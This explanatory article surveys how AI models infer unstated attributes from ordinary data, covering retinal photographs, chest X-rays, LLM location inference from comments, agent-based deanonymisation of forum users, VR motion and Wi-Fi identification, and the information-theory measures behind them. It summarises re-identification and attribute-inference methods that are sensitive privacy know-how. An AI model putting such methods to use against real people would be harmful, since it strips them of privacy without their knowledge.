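# Unexpected inferences: what AI models read from ordinary data, and how to test for it

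## What counts as an inference nobody expected?

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients and found that the networks could tell women's eyes from men's. Ophthalmologists had not known that the photographs held this information.

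An unexpected inference occurs when an AI model takes in data that people regard as ordinary and outputs a fact that they did not know the data contained. The fact is an attribute of a person or a thing, such as the sex of a patient or the town where someone took a holiday snapshot. A latent inferential ability is a model's capacity to infer an attribute on which nobody has yet tested it. The ability to sort retinas by sex was latent until somebody tested for it. Latent abilities complicate the work of evaluating AI systems and of deciding in advance whether a dataset is safe to release.

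Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can leak personal details by repeating passages of their training text. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, divide privacy incidents into five types and distinguish this leakage from "indirect attribute inference", where a model works out somebody's age or location from material that does not state it. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond Memorization* that memorisation can expose only what was in the training data, whereas a model can draw inferences from anything a user gives it, including a text written that morning. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorisation or with cryptographic protection of users' chats. The remaining 8% covered attribute inference and two other types of incident.

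"Nobody expected" is imprecise because people expect different things. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), whose title refers to personally identifiable information, surveyed 240 adults in the United States about their expectations. Each participant read four short texts and estimated how likely it was that a language model could infer each of eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. Each text revealed exactly one of the eight. Participants did only slightly better than chance. The texts were synthetic imitations of online comments, and people may judge their own writing differently.

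### Data, people and models

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the data contain a fact, whether a person can read it there, and whether a model can.

Data contain an attribute, in the statistical sense, when someone with the data could in principle guess the attribute better than someone without them. This depends on the data and the population they come from, and it holds whether or not anyone tries to guess the attribute.

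Whether a person can infer the attribute depends on what that person knows. Staab and colleagues give the example of an online comment that complains about always getting stuck at a nasty intersection, waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns. The writer of such a comment does not intend to disclose a location, and most readers would not work it out, though another Melbourne driver would recognise the city at once.

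Models vary in the same way. Ophthalmologists cannot detect sex from retinal photographs above chance level, according to Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, while networks trained for the task can. *LMOD+* (2025), a benchmark of eye images, tested general vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, on the same task. The best of the 21 models with a score got 51% right, where guessing gives 50%. One model's failure is therefore weak evidence that the data are safe. A model's success shows that something in that collection of data is associated with the attribute, but that could be the eye itself or, say, the camera.

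### Three kinds of unexpected inference

Models can make some inferences that experts cannot. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) repeated the retinal result in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* and noted that retina specialists "cannot readily perform this task". A doctor who cannot see an attribute in a photograph has no reason to warn the patient that the photograph reveals it.

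Other inferences are within a skilled person's reach but take a lot of time. The standard example is tracing a pseudonymous account, one run under an invented name, to its owner. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave this job to AI agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as web search, and paid between $1 and $4 per profile. They stress that the agents relied on the same signals a good investigator would recognise. The agents lowered the price of the search, and high cost had been the main protection for pseudonymous writers. Privacy researchers call this protection practical obscurity.

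Other inferences only seem to succeed. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to identify patients who avoid beer or refried beans from their knee X-rays. The networks "should not be able to do" this (study quoted in the Medical Independent, 2025), but they did better than guessing. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from the researchers' own institution, attributes this to confounding variables such as differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers. Such a pattern, which predicts the label in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the trait of interest, is called a shortcut.

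The size of a score does not distinguish a shortcut from a real signal. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the knee networks scored 0.63 for refried beans and 0.73 for beer. Poplin and colleagues' networks scored 0.71 for smoking, slightly below beer, even though smoking could plausibly leave traces in the blood vessels of the eye.

### Two routes to the ability

Poplin and colleagues built a classifier, a model with one narrow job. Training a classifier starts with a large set of examples for which the answer is already known. The network's 22 million parameters begin at random values. For each image, the network outputs a prediction, and the training program compares it with the true label and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. No one specifies which features of the eye matter. After many repetitions, the researchers test the network on patients whose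 images were not used in training.

Researchers still have to choose the attribute beforehand and obtain labels for it, usually in quantity. In the retinal studies that Delavari and colleagues compared, the score for sex was 0.97 with about 1.8 million training images, 0.93 with about 174,000, and between 0.60 and 0.75 with two or three thousand. Scores clearly rose with the number of images, but the studies also differ in their patients and methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Expertise matters less than it did. Korot and colleagues, the clinicians who obtained the 0.93, wrote no code and used a commercial Google tool that designs and tunes the network automatically.

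The hook turn is an example of a different route, where someone asks a general model. Its developer trained it on a wide range of text, or text and images, without intending it to locate commuters. Staab and colleagues emphasise that an adversary working this way no longer needs to collect a training set or build anything. They tested nine off-the-shelf language models on eight attributes of Reddit users, and the best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

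A sex classifier infers the attribute someone built it to infer. A general model comes with no list of the attributes it can infer, so an evaluator has to consider any attribute a user could name in a question. This is why most of the difficulty in anticipating latent abilities comes from general models.

Asking a model directly has its limits, as the eye images showed. *LMOD+* attributes the failure to the method, because its models had received no training for the task, whereas earlier networks trained for it had scored 0.89 to 0.91 on sex. Most of the models were also small and from an older generation, and the benchmark gives no sex score for GPT-4o, the best-known of them. Güler, Kraus and colleagues tested stronger models in *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography* (2026). In March 2026 they showed 50 X-rays of broken wrists to five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1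 Pro, and asked for the patient's sex as a side question. Always answering "male" would have been right 56% of the time, and most of the models scored near or below that. Fifty images and one fixed prompt are too few to show the best these models can do. Still, the contrast with the hook turn suggests a possible explanation. A language model can learn Melbourne's traffic rules from what people have written about them, but it seems that nobody has written down how to tell a woman's retina from a man's.

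### How to read the scores

The 0-to-1 scale above is the AUC ("area under the curve"). The model scores each photograph for how likely it is to show a woman's eye, and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen woman's photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen man's. At 0.97, the model ranks 97 in 100 such pairs correctly.

An AUC measures only ranking. To label an individual, someone has to pick a cut-off above which the answer counts as "yes". Recall and precision measure the two kinds of error that can follow. Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the model finds. Precision is the share of its positive answers that are right. Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the identifying details and checked whether the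 agent could recover the names. It proposed 251 names, of which 226 were correct, so precision was 90% (226 out of 251) and recall was 67% (226 out of 338). A stricter cut-off usually raises precision and lowers recall, because the model gives fewer positive answers in doubtful cases.

Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common the attribute is in the tested population. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity (the share of people without the attribute whom the test correctly clears). If 200 of 10,000 people tested, or 2%, have the attribute, the test finds 180 of them. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,800, or 980 people. Of the 1,160 positive results, 180 are correct, or about 15.5%.

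Written as a formula, with *s* for sensitivity, *c* for specificity and *b* for the base rate, precision equals *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)). The same test gives very different results as *b* changes:

| Base rate | Correct positives per 10,000 people | False positives per 10,000 people | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 2% | 180 | 980 | 15.5% |
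| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

Sex is one of the easier cases in this table because both sexes are common. Korot and colleagues report 88.8% sensitivity, 83.6% specificity and 87.3% precision on a test set in which 56% of the patients were women. For an attribute that 2% of people have, a test with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right in only about 10% of its positive answers. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, doesn't reveal this problem, since a program that always answered "no" would be 98% accurate.

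The same arithmetic applies to tracing accounts. Lermen and colleagues point out that when few of the accounts under study have a true match among the candidates, most of an attacker's guesses will be false. All 338 of their forum users had a LinkedIn profile to find, so the 90% precision was measured under favourable conditions.

### Two groups of people with something to lose

A test can do damage even when 85% of its positive results are wrong. In the worked example, a positive result raises the probability that a person has the attribute from 2% to about 15%, nearly eightfold. Someone looking for the 200 people who have it can find 180 of them by searching a list of 1,160 people instead of all 10,000.

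An employer, an insurer or a relative may act against the 980 people with a false label. These people never made a statement they could correct, and to clear themselves they may have to disclose something they would rather keep private, such as a medical record.

For the 180 people whom the test labels correctly, the problem is that the answer is true, so a right to have errors corrected does not help them. They could hardly have withheld information they did not know they were giving, and knowing might not have helped much either. Wang and colleagues told participants which attribute a text revealed and asked them to rewrite it so that a model could no longer infer it. The rewriting worked in 28% of cases.

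Better models help people who would have been falsely labeled but harm those who are correctly identified. If specificity in the example rises from 90% to 99.8%, the number of people with a false label falls from 980 to about 20. The same 180 people remain exposed, and whoever holds the list can now be 90% sure of each name on it.

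## Why do ordinary data reveal more than people notice?

A trained network can usually tell from a photograph of a retina whether it is a woman's or a man's, which an ophthalmologist cannot do. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, can explain this because it distinguishes the information in a photograph from the part that a particular observer can extract.

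### Mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty about an attribute *Y*, or its entropy, is

*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*),

where the sum runs over the possible values of the attribute and *p*(*y*) is the share of the population with each value. Sex, with two roughly equal groups, has an entropy of about 1 bit. An attribute that 2% of people have has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, because "no" is nearly always the right guess.

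Mutual information is the amount by which some data *X* reduce this uncertainty:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*).

The last term is the average uncertainty that remains after an observer has seen *X* and made the best possible use of it. Mutual information is zero only if the data and the attribute are statistically independent.

The data-processing inequality is a theorem stating that if *Z* is computed from *X* alone, then *I*(*Z*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*). Enlarging a photograph, sharpening it or feeding it to a neural network cannot add information about the patient. If a network guesses the patient's sex better than chance, the information was already in the photograph.

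A model's success therefore sets a minimum for the information in the data, but a model that fails may have missed information that is there. Korot and colleagues' classifier predicts sex from retinal photographs. Women made up 56% of its test set, so the uncertainty about sex was 0.99 bits. With the sensitivity and specificity they reported, the classifier's answers reduce this to 0.57 bits. Apart from sampling error, the photographs must hold at least 0.42 bits of information about sex, regardless of what a doctor can see in them.

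The argument holds only if *X* is the model's only source of information about the person. If the file name includes the patient's name, or the model can search the web, the answer may have come from there instead. General knowledge does not violate this condition. Knowing that Melbourne drivers make hook turns reveals nothing about who wrote a particular comment, but it lets a model use information already in the comment.

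### Usable information

Mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's definition, the messages hold a lot of information about the opponent's plans because unlimited computation would break the code, but someone who cannot break it learns almost nothing from them.

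Their alternative, V-information, depends on who is looking. *V* stands for a family of predictors, meaning all the ways of guessing that are open to a given observer. Each predictor assigns probabilities to the possible answers and pays a penalty of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true one. Let *H*ᵥ(*Y*) be the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the family can achieve without seeing the data, and *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) the lowest it can achieve with them. Then

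*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*).

If *V* contains every possible predictor, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing the data can increase it. For example, decrypting a message makes its contents usable to a program that reads only plain English, although the mutual information stays the same.

A retinal photograph contains close to zero V-information about sex for ophthalmologists, but at least 0.42 bits for a family of predictors that includes Korot and colleagues' network. With a fixed prompt, the general vision-language models in the *LMOD+* benchmark were a narrower family of predictors than the same models would be after training on labelled retinal photographs.

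V-information is easier to measure than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for complex data such as images. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from a finite sample comes close to the true V-information if the sample is large enough for the complexity of the predictors. However, each estimate covers only one attribute and one family of predictors. A hospital could measure how much today's networks can infer about patients' sex from its images, but it would not learn what they can infer about an attribute it had not labelled, or what next year's networks could infer.

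The measure is also an average over a population. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which uses the same framework, describes a version for single cases that can be negative, meaning that the model would have predicted better without the input. A dataset can therefore expose some people badly while making the model's guesses about others worse.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that does not require anyone to name an attribute first. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from a dataset. A rough way to estimate it is to train a network on the data, plot its error during training, and take the area between that curve and the final error. Randomly generated passwords score low because they contain no pattern to learn, while pictures of animals score high. An evaluator looking for latent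 abilities would also need to know which tasks the structure helps with, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity does not indicate this. A data holder could not tell from a high score whether the structure included the patients' sex.

### Many weak cues

Information can be spread so thinly over an image that no single feature looks informative. Suppose a photograph contains many cues, and each predicts the person's sex correctly 55% of the time. One cue carries about 0.007 bits of information, and a doctor who relied on it would be wrong 45% of the time.

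A majority vote over 100 of these cues is right about 84% of the time if the cues err independently. On average 55 cues are correct, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5. The majority is wrong when fewer than 50 are correct. That threshold is one standard deviation below the average, so this happens about 16% of the time. With 400 cues, the average is 220 correct and the standard deviation is about 10. The halfway mark of 200 is then two standard deviations below the average, and accuracy rises to about 98%.

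For *n* cues that are each right with probability *p*, the accuracy of the vote is approximately

Φ( (*p* − ½)√*n* / √(*p*(1 − *p*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. Accuracy rises because the expected lead of the correct side grows in proportion to *n*, and the random scatter only in proportion to √*n*.

Real cues often share a cause, and then they tend to be wrong together. If the errors of any two cues have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* cues are worth only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/*ρ*, however many cues there are. Even slight correlations reduce accuracy a lot:

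| Number of cues, each 55% accurate | Independent | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 25 | 69% | 67% | 61% |
| 100 | 84% | 76% | 62% |
| 400 | 98% | 82% | 62% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 84% | 62% |

A trained network can do better than a simple vote among cues because it can give reliable cues more weight and learn to correct for errors that several cues share. People are poor at this. Combining many faint cues may be one reason networks can detect a patient's race in X-rays where radiologists see no sign of it.

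### How many bits identify a person?

Each bit of information halves the number of candidates. About 33 bits can single out one person among the eight billion alive, since log₂ of eight billion is 32.9. A fact true of a fraction *f* of the population supplies −log₂ *f* bits. Sex supplies about 1 bit, and a birthday without the year about 8.5. The bits from two facts add up in full only if the facts are independent. Height and arm length, for example, supply some of the same information.

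Three everyday facts can be enough to single out most people in the United States. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used summary tables from the 1990 US census and estimated that 216 million of 248 million people (87%) had a unique combination of five-digit postcode, sex and full date of birth. The figure was 53% with the town in place of the postcode, and 18% with the county.

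The voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, covered five postcodes, two sexes and about 100 years of birth dates, which makes 5 × 2 × 365 × 100 = 365,000 possible combinations. The city had only 54,805 registered voters, so most of them were the only voter with their combination. Sweeney bought the list, which included names and addresses, for twenty dollars. States were sharing hospital records with researchers and companies. These records often left out the patient's name but gave their postcode, birth date and sex, so anyone with both files could match them.

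The 87% is an estimate from population counts. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle later repeated the exercise with the 2000 census and found that 63% of people were unique, but describes the results as generally in agreement with the earlier ones.

How much a fact reveals about a person also depends on where they live. Being under 65 is common in most places, but one Chicago postcode in the 1990 census consisted mainly of a retirement community and had fewer than 12 residents under that age. People can't easily judge how much a fact reveals about them because they don't know how many of their neighbours share it.

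### Movement in virtual reality

Hardly anyone would think of the motion data from a virtual-reality headset as personal. The headset and two hand controllers record their position and orientation, typically 60 to 144 times a second, so the game can draw the scene. Multiplayer games also send this data through a server to the other players, whose devices use it to animate the user's avatar.

*Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this stream identifies people. The recordings came from *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slice oncoming blocks in time to music. Enthusiasts install an extension that posts their scores to a public leaderboard, along with recordings of their movements so that others can check the scores. The dataset had about 2.7 million recordings from 55,541 players in more than 40 countries.

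For each sliced block, the researchers summarised the player's movement in the second before and the second after the cut, and added details such as the block's position and the angle of the cut. This made 232 numbers per two-second sample. They trained decision-tree classifiers on five minutes of data per player and tested them on separate sessions, nearly always from other days. Accuracy depended on how much movement the model saw:

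| Length of recording | Correct player picked out of 55,541 |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 48.45% |
| 10 seconds | 73.20% |
| 60 seconds | 92.78% |
| 100 seconds | 94.33% |

A random guess would be right 0.0018% of the time.

Part of the result comes from body size. The eight most useful numbers mostly reflected height and arm length. Nair and colleagues estimate that these eight supply about 12 bits of information, enough to tell apart some 4,000 people, but separating 55,541 takes 15.8 bits. Movement patterns supplied the rest and accounted for 74% of the information the model used overall. Players became easier to identify with practice, probably because experienced players respond to the same blocks in the same way. The model recognised those with 100 or more recordings over 99.5% of the time.

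People can extract some of this information too. In a 1977 experiment that Nair and colleagues cite, participants watched moving points of light attached to the bodies of six people and recognised their friends 38% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. But people have had no reason to learn to tell 55,541 people apart by how they swing a sword.

The study has two limits. Every player in the test had also supplied training data, so the study did not test whether the model could detect a player who was not in its training data. Many of the 232 numbers also describe how players slice blocks, which they do in few other games.

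#### From identity to personal attributes

In a companion study, *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023) examined what the same movements reveal about people who were not in the model's training data. They collected survey answers from 1,006 *Beat Saber* players and turned them into 50 two-way questions, such as whether a player was old or young, or rich or poor. They trained one network per question and tested it on other players. Each network received the first 1,024 frames of a recording, roughly 7 to 17 seconds, and the researchers averaged its predictions over 100 recordings of each player. Both answers were equally common in the tests, so guessing would score 50%.

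Accuracy was significantly better than guessing, at the 5% level, for 41 of the 50 attributes. Chance alone would produce two or three such results. The networks were right for 87% of players on height, 78% on age, 73% on whether the player had ever married, 69% on income and 63% on whether the player reported any mental disability. Accuracy was 58% on political orientation and 52% on colour blindness, and the colour blindness result was no better than chance.

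Many of these signals are weak. An accuracy of 63% on a balanced yes-or-no question provides only about 0.05 bits of information. Most tests also involved only 60 to 100 players. For height and other continuous measurements, the researchers usually left out people near the middle, which makes the task easier. Some of the inferences may also be indirect. Marriage probably doesn't affect how someone swings a controller, but age does, and older people are more likely to have married. Indirect inferences reduce a player's privacy as much as direct ones.

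The results for country show the effect of correlated cues. The network identified a player's country correctly 60.3% of the time from a single recording, and 81.7% of the time when results from 100 recordings were averaged. If the errors in those recordings had been independent, averaging would have raised accuracy to about 98%. The errors were probably correlated because a player brings the same body, habits and equipment to every recording, so a feature that causes an error in one recording tends to cause the same error in others.

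#### Later headset studies

Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 134 papers on the privacy risks of headset motion, 100 of which had appeared since August 2022. They warn against comparing accuracy figures without checking the number of candidates, since 50% accuracy is no better than chance with two people but far better than chance with 55,000. The 50 papers on defences had between 4 and 56,082 participants, with a median of 61.

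The review also shows that a method for one inference can be adapted to another with little work. A researcher who has a network for identifying people can often keep the recordings and the learning algorithm, replace the names in the training labels with each person's gender, and train again. Yet of the 62 papers on attacks, 49 studied recognition, only eight studied health, and only seven looked at more than one kind of risk. Researchers have therefore found few attributes in motion data partly because they have tried few labels.

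Identification gets harder as time passes or the activity changes. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues, 2026) cites a field study in which accuracy fell from 86% to 71% over time, and another in which a model identified people across five different games with 78.5% accuracy. For the paper's own benchmark, 71 people played the adventure game *Half-Life: Alyx* for about 45 minutes on each of two days. The researchers trained eight kinds of network on the first session and tested them on the second, which covered a different chapter of the game. All eight ranked the right player higher when given longer stretches of movement.

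Some models no longer need retraining for each new group of people. *Versatile User Identification in Extended Reality using Pretrained Similarity-Learning* (2023) describes a network that learns to measure how similar two movement recordings are. After training on *Half-Life: Alyx* players, it also worked well on a separate dataset with different people, tasks and headsets. This weakens the objection that the *Beat Saber* result depends on slicing blocks, although identifying one person among 55,541 remains a much harder test.

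### Wi-Fi signals

Wi-Fi can identify people who carry no device. Modern routers use beamforming to shape the radio signal towards each connected device. To make this possible, the devices regularly broadcast unencrypted reports of how the signal reaches them. A human body in the room alters the paths of the radio waves, so the reports change as someone walks through. According to *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025), the designers of the Wi-Fi standard intended these reports only for adjusting the connection.

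For *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) recorded this feedback for 197 people and trained a model to recognise them across different walking styles and viewing angles. The model identified people with up to 99.5% accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers identify people through ordinary Wi-Fi routers with 99.5% accuracy*. The method uses standard equipment and requires no access to the network. Todt told Physics World that the trained model needs only a few seconds to identify someone.

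Telling 197 people apart takes 7.6 bits of information, less than half of what the *Beat Saber* model needed, and the researchers had recordings of known people to train on. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that an office router could recognise regular staff than that it could name a passer-by. New Atlas' *Ordinary Wi-Fi can identify people with nearly 100% accuracy* reports that the researchers want privacy safeguards in IEEE 802.11bf, a coming Wi-Fi standard for sensing people and objects. They have released their recordings for non-commercial research so that others can test defences.

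## What can models see in medical images that doctors could not?

Hospitals keep medical images with records of each patient's age, sex and diagnoses, so researchers can train a network to predict almost any recorded fact from an image. Doctors have examined such images for decades, so it is fairly clear what a person can see in them.

### Age, sex and blood pressure from the retina

Poplin and colleagues, most of them at Google, wanted a quick way to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease. Doctors calculate this risk from factors such as age, sex, smoking and blood pressure, but records often lack some of them. A camera can photograph the retina's blood vessels without surgery, so the researchers trained neural networks to predict the risk factors from retinal photographs. They trained the networks on photographs from 48,101 people in UK Biobank, a study of mostly healthy British volunteers,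 and 236,234 patients of EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. They tested the networks on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank and 999 others from EyePACS.

The AUC for sex was 0.97 in both groups, and for smoking it was 0.71. For attributes measured in numbers, the researchers compared the networks with a program that ignores the photograph and guesses the average for everyone:

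| Attribute | Networks' average error | Average error when guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Age (UK Biobank) | 3.26 years | 7.06 years |
| Age (EyePACS) | 3.42 years | 8.48 years |
| Systolic blood pressure | 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 6.42 mmHg | 7.83 mmHg |
| Body-mass index | 3.29 | 3.62 |
| HbA1c (long-term blood sugar) | 1.39 points | 1.67 points |

The networks accounted for 74% to 82% of the variation in age, but only 36% of the variation in systolic pressure, 13% in body-mass index and 9% in blood sugar. Predicted systolic pressure levelled off above about 150 mmHg, the range that most concerns doctors.

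Some of the weaker results may be indirect. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so a network that can estimate age to within about three years can produce a fair estimate of blood pressure without detecting any sign of it. The same doubt applies to the team's attempt to predict heart attacks and other major cardiovascular events over the next five years. The photograph alone gave an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for the patient's age alone. SCORE, a standard European risk calculator, reached 0.72, and adding the network's prediction did not improve it. Only 105 people in the test group had such an event, so all these figures are uncertain.

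To see which parts of the eye mattered, the researchers trained simpler networks that produce a heat map with each prediction. Three ophthalmologists looked at 100 maps per attribute without knowing which attribute each map was for. For systolic pressure, 98% of the maps highlighted blood vessels. For sex, 78% highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and 71% highlighted the vessels. A heat map shows where a network finds information but not what the information is. These maps also came from weaker networks than the ones that scored 0.97.

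### The dispute over replication

In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020) asked whether features that ophthalmologists already knew how to measure could explain the result for sex. They took about 40 measurements from the right eyes of 112 healthy young volunteers, including the colour at eight spots around the optic disc, the angles of the main vessels and the shape of the disc. The men's retinas were redder. The researchers attribute this to men having a thinner choroid, the layer behind the retina, so its large vessels show through more. In women, the upper artery ran closer to the centre of vision. A formula combining seven of the measurements distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.78.

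Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues later objected in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023) that Yamashita's team had tested all these features on one small dataset without correcting for the number of tests. Forty tests at the usual 5% level would produce about two false findings by chance. Many of the colour differences would survive a strict correction for 40 tests, but the differences in vessel angle and disc shape would not.

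Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) raised a more basic complaint in a letter replying to Yamashita's paper and sharing its title, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*. They pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the Google result. Google had not shared its model or explained it in detail, so ophthalmologists could only speculate about what it had detected, and their suggestions included, half-jokingly, traces of mascara.

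Dieck's team then trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs and published it. The network identified sex correctly 82.9% of the time. The team used it to test possible explanations, including one based on X chromosomes. Women usually have two, and each cell switches one off at random, which might leave a patchwork pattern in the retina that men lack. People with Turner syndrome are female but have only one X chromosome, so they would lack the patchwork too. The network classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so the researchers rejected this explanation.

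They also covered small parts of 120 photographs with a grey square, one position at a time, and recorded how the network's answer changed. Covering the area around the optic disc strongly affected the answer in 80% of the photographs. This drew their attention to the angles between the vessels there, a feature that Yamashita's team had arrived at from prior knowledge of the eye.

An online quiz tested whether people could use the vessel angles. Participants read a tutorial, practised on 50 photographs with feedback and judged another 50. The 210 people who finished averaged 54% accuracy, and the ophthalmologists did no better than the others. Combining everyone's answers raised accuracy only to 58%, perhaps because people who had learned the same rule failed on the same photographs. The angles are therefore at most a small part of what the network detects.

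### What later replications settle

Dieck's replication made a programming error at Google an unlikely explanation, but it used UK Biobank, one of Google's two image collections. A peculiarity of that collection could have misled both teams. Ruling this out requires testing an existing model on photographs from elsewhere or training a new one on a different population.

Korot and colleagues did the first of these, testing their no-code model on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Accuracy fell to 78.6%, from 86.5% on UK Biobank, where they had trained it. Moorfields used a different camera model, but disease seems to explain most of the drop. The model was right for 69.4% of eyes with damage at the fovea, the small pit that gives sharp central vision, compared with 85.4% of the other eyes, which is close to its UK Biobank accuracy. The fovea may therefore hold part of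 the signal, although eyes with a damaged fovea may well have other damage.

The same team failed to predict age, because the Google tool they used could not handle continuous quantities and sorting patients into age bands did not work. Someone who knew only of this attempt might have concluded that retinal photographs do not reveal age.

In *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021) instead trained a new network on Malay, Indian and Chinese adults in Singapore. They used 172,170 photographs of 9,956 people and reserved a fifth of them for testing. The AUC was 0.87 for single photographs and 0.94 for all of a person's photographs combined, but only 0.69 on 649 photographs that did not show the optic disc. Much of the signal therefore seems to lie in or near the disc, and some elsewhere.

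A review, *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health*, notes that most studies of sex prediction tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. An exception was a model by Rim and colleagues, which scored between 0.80 and 0.91 on four outside datasets. In Rim's work, predictions of other attributes lost more accuracy on outside data. *Prediction of systemic biomarkers from retinal photographs* reports that the model explained 42% of the variation in height in the original population but only 8% to 28% in others.

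These studies answer Dieck's complaint. Several teams have found the signal for sex with their own code, in different populations and with different cameras. Mascara is also an unlikely explanation, because Munk and colleagues predicted sex from scans of the retina's internal layers. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* gives their AUC as 0.90 for full three-dimensional scans and 0.80 for ordinary retinal photographs. The replications do not show that a model with an AUC of 0.97 in one population will score as well in another.

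Models can also predict age and sex from other medical data. *Investigating the capability of deep learning models to predict age* reports an AUC of up to 0.88 for sex from images of the front of the eye. Attia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic reported in 2019 that a network could predict sex from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, with an AUC of 0.97. Its estimates of age were off by about seven years on average.

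### Teaching doctors to see the difference

Delavari and colleagues tried to work out how a network tells male eyes from female ones, so that people could learn to do it too. They trained a network on a small set of about 3,300 photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUC was 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another, far below Google's result. They examined heat maps and photographs that a program had altered to make the network more confident that the eye was male or female. The "more male" versions had more vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc.

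The researchers turned these impressions into 14 specific hypotheses, such as that men have more vessel branches. They tested them on 100 new photographs, and nine showed a significant difference. They retested those nine on another 400, this time correcting for the number of tests, and five remained significant. In men, the vessels were longer overall, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina. The ring around the optic disc was also darker in men.

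The first test was not enough, because in the second the difference in the number of branches shrank from 1.07 standard deviations to 0.27. The largest difference that remained was 0.30 standard deviations, in the number of branching points. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, someone who counted these points perfectly and always guessed that the eye with more of them was the man's would be right for only about 58% of male–female pairs.

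Twenty-six ophthalmologists then took a test with 100 such pairs. They picked the man's eye 51.6% of the time, no better than chance. After about 15 minutes of training, they scored 65.9%. Thirty-one people with no experience of retinal images improved about as much, from 52.0% to 66.2%. The training combined an explanation of the features with 50 practice pairs and feedback, so participants may also have learned cues that the explanation didn't mention.

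These percentages can be compared directly with the networks' scores, because an AUC is the chance of ranking such a pair correctly. The trained doctors did about as well as the network used to generate the hypotheses, but scored far below 0.97. No one has yet described most of what the best networks detect in a way that a doctor could learn.

### Race in X-rays

Poplin and colleagues' networks could also infer ethnicity from the retina to some extent. This is less surprising, since the amount of pigment in the eye varies between populations. An X-ray does not show pigment, and radiologists generally assumed it could not reveal a patient's race.

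*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption on three large collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston (53,073 patients), CheXpert from Stanford (65,400) and one from Emory University in Atlanta (90,518). The labels were the patients' own descriptions of their race, so the networks were predicting how people identify themselves. Gichoya and colleagues regard race as a social and legal category, not a biological one. The study covered Asian, Black and White patients, because other groups were too small or inconsistently recorded.

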